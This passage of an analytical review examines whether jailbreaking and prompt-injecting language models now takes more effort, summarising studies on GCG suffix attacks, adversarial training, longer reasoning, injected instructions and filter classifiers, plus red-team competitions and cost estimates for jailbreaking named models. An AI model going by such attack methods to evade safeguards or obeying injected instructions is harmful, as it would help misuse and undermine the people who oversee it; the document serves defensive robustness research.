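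Results from the competition are harder to interpret. With MELON in place, the success rate of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, although adding a detector should not make a model easier to attack. The prizes went to the shortest successful prompts, so people who had found a successful prompt kept submitting shorter versions, which raised the success rate wherever an early success came easily. To measure how much a defence slows attackers down, researchers would have to compare similar attackers with and without it, giving them the same time and the same goal.

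## Whether attacks on language models now cost more

Skilled attackers have broken nearly every text generator they have studied closely, so the best evidence of progress is in how much effort an attack takes. A model that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak is safer in practice than one that takes ten minutes.

Researchers measure the effort an attack takes in expert hours, queries or computation per success. All three depend on what attackers already know, since inventing a jailbreak may take days but copying a published one takes seconds. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill bypassed V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

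### One answer or a whole project

In many recent tests, attackers try to find a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define this as a method of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They argue that a non-expert who wanted to build a weapon would need a universal jailbreak, because the project has many steps and they couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

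Universal jailbreaks are harder to find than jailbreaks that work once. A method with a 60% chance of success on each of eight questions would answer all eight only 1.7% of the time if the successes were independent. (They usually aren't, because a method that disguises one question will often disguise the others.) The time needed to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't measure how quickly an attacker could get a single forbidden answer.

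### Model size and computing power

If larger models were harder to attack, attacks would require more resources as models grew, even without special effort by developers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into text classifiers for up to six tasks, such as recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The main attack was GCG with a ten-token suffix.

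Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when models had to say which of two words was longer. Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests under attack, and there the larger models were consistently more robust. But these chatbots had already received safety training, which may work better on larger models.

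Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of the pool and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

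To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues measured the computation A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent computation D on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie near straight lines, which correspond to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where c and s are constants for each model. The slope s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains more from added computation. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's cost. But larger models had higher curves, and if that trend continues, attacks on very large models will eventually cost more than the defence.

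The slope also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who only has to train the model once, while the attacker needs more computation for every message. In one spam test, adversarial training used 0.001% as much computation as the model's original training. An attack that used a tenth of that amount on a single message succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards.

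Training against suffixes did not reliably protect models of any size from the same attack when the tokens came at the start of the prompt. Larger models resisted the attack better than small ones when the tokens came near the end.

These results follow the same pattern as in vision, where scale also helps most when combined with adversarial training, and undefended CLIP scores zero under attack despite its size. The text classifiers had lower attack success rates than the best CIFAR-10 classifier, but their attacker had far fewer possible changes to choose from. Ten tokens carry about 156 bits, compared with about 12,600 for a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image within 8/255.

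### Longer reasoning

Recent language models can reason in writing before they answer, and developers can lengthen this reasoning without retraining the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. Neither model had adversarial training for the study's tasks.

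In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked stretch of text written by an attacker, who wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Some attacks filled the text with examples of wrong answers, and others used a second language model that could try 25 times and learn from its failures. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. Longer reasoning helped even against attacks on embeddings, though an attacker who could set enough embeddings to any values still succeeded almost every time.

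More reasoning did not help when an attacking model could freely reword harmful requests; the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity in the rules than to a lack of robustness, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and got general information that OpenAI's policies allow. They may be right, but ambiguous requests are a large part of what a deployed chatbot has to handle.

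Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A success took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. At each of the three levels in between, it took about 16. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the doubling is a rough estimate.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The injections were fixed test cases, not optimised against each model, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

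A longer output gives a generator more chances to correct itself, but Wu and colleagues point out that reasoning also creates more text that could be harmful. The risk builds up with every token, as it does over an attacker's repeated tries. If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, 1% of 100-token chains of reasoning and 80% of 16,000-token chains would contain at least one harmful token. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's robustness to injections fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning limit rose. This matters if users can read the reasoning, or if the model can take actions while it reasons.

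### Reasoning about attacked images

Reasoning was much less useful against altered pixels. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning shown. The model also became more accurate on the unaltered pictures, so some of this gain may come from better recognition in general.

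McDonald and colleagues propose that a model can reason its way past an attack only if it still perceives the attacked picture reasonably well, which requires adversarial training. They asked three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA to identify the Attack-Bard pictures, with and without reasoning first:

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean pictures, without → with reasoning | Attacked pictures, without → with reasoning |
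|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light, image encoder only | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 points for the two hardened models. With 200 pictures, these gains are too close together to support the hypothesis on their own.

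A test with full access to the weights gives stronger support. McDonald and colleagues used PGD to change an image's pixels by up to 64/255 each until the model gave a chosen wrong description of an object. They then repeated the attack with a prompt that contained the correct description five times and instructions to trust the text over the image. This raised the average number of PGD steps from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, which was adversarially trained on images, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. With a limit of 16/255, no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded within 100 steps. Extra computation at inference therefore seems to add to the benefit of adversarial training on images, not replace it.

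### Filters around the model

Separate classifiers that monitor a conversation and can stop it have produced the largest increases in the effort an attack takes. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another model generates the training examples, guided by a written list of permitted and forbidden content called the "constitution". In the original design, one classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut the answer off at any token.

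Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype guarded model. Anthropic counts 183 active participants over two months, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent over 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some participants extracted harmful information. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. A later version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

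The protection did not hold completely. The Decoder (2025) reports that in a public challenge in February 2025, someone passed all eight levels, though not with a universal jailbreak, after participants had collectively sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in which attackers found four universal jailbreaks for a system of the original design, after an average of 27 hours each.

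Cunningham and colleagues then compared that system with three successors. The "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with its prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The two-stage system sends only suspicious conversations to its more compute-intensive classifier. The production system, mentioned earlier, uses a linear probe as its first stage. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

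| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Running cost, original design = 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Running costs clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the original design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

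Even a successful attack can make a language model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer, and measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions disguised in the same way. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Someone attacking an image classifier doesn't have this problem, because they only want a wrong label.

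### Minutes, hours and dollars

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has the broadest independent evidence. Its staff have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, but the effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, jailbreaking one leading system took ten minutes of expert time, because a publicly known attack worked. Jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The experts presumably also became more skilled in those six months, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

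Robustness has improved mostly where developers have worked to improve it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that the institute's team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. He calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", but a thirtyfold difference within one model is hard to explain by chance.

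More capable models were barely more robust. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that increasing a model's size does not, on its own, reliably make it more robust. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment in separate classifiers and extra training.

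Tests from mid-2026 show the same unevenness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests from the same month, in which Cisco asked major chatbots about biological weapons in conversations of up to five turns. No model resisted completely, and success rates reached 88%. Both results can be right, because a model may answer some harmful questions even when attackers have no reliable way to make it answer all of them.

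### The model and the system around it

Most of this evidence is about whole systems, and much of the protection comes from outside the text generator. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with and without its classifiers, using jailbreaks kept out of the classifiers' training. The chatbot blocked 14% of the attempts alone and over 95% with the classifiers. Attackers who have the weights can switch such filters off, and the AI Security Institute found that open models are broken about as quickly as the least defended closed ones.

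The filters are text classifiers, which output a single verdict. The clearest increase in the effort an attack takes is therefore partly a success for text classification, which had seemed no more robust than image classification when attackers could see the model's scores and search freely. People attacking Constitutional Classifiers can't see the weights and learn only whether their prompt got through. Text generation also makes attacks harder, because the filter can check a long answer at every token, and the attacker has to keep the answer both disguised and useful.

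Developers also ban accounts, block the attacks they discover and keep details of their defences secret. Someone who ran an image classifier as an online service could do all of this too. They could hide the weights, limit queries, ban users who submit many near-identical pictures, and reject suspicious images. Rejection would help a classifier less than it helps a language model, because a rejected picture still has no label.

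Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems reduce harm, but warn that their complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous, repeatable tests. An outsider who fails to break a deployed chatbot can't tell whether the model resisted the attack, a filter blocked it, or the company had just patched that vulnerability.

Some companies are also making the model itself harder to attack. Constantin reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) that OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. This resembles adversarial training more than filtering does. OpenAI considers the attacker too effective to release, so other researchers can't use it to check the result.

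### What an equal comparison would need

A fair comparison requires giving attackers the same access to both kinds of model. Researchers could remove a chatbot's filters and give attackers its weights, as image researchers do with classifiers. Or they could put an adversarially trained image classifier behind an online service with hidden weights, query limits and a detector, then pay people to fool it.

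The attacks' goals would also have to match. A universal jailbreak is more like a single perturbation that fools a classifier on most pictures than one that changes the label of one picture. Researchers would also have to count the chatbot's needless refusals alongside the classifier's lost accuracy and rejected pictures.

A single figure for attack effort would still be misleading, because the relationship between effort and success differs between the two kinds of model. Against the best image classifiers, attacks much stronger than a short PGD run add very little success within the 8/255 limit. Against the text models that Howe and colleagues tested, success kept rising smoothly as the attacker put in more effort. Researchers would therefore need to plot success against effort for both. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers would be a convenient starting point, since the labels are fixed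 and the attacker has full access to the model and a ten-token limit. An image classifier could go through the same procedure with PGD in place of GCG.
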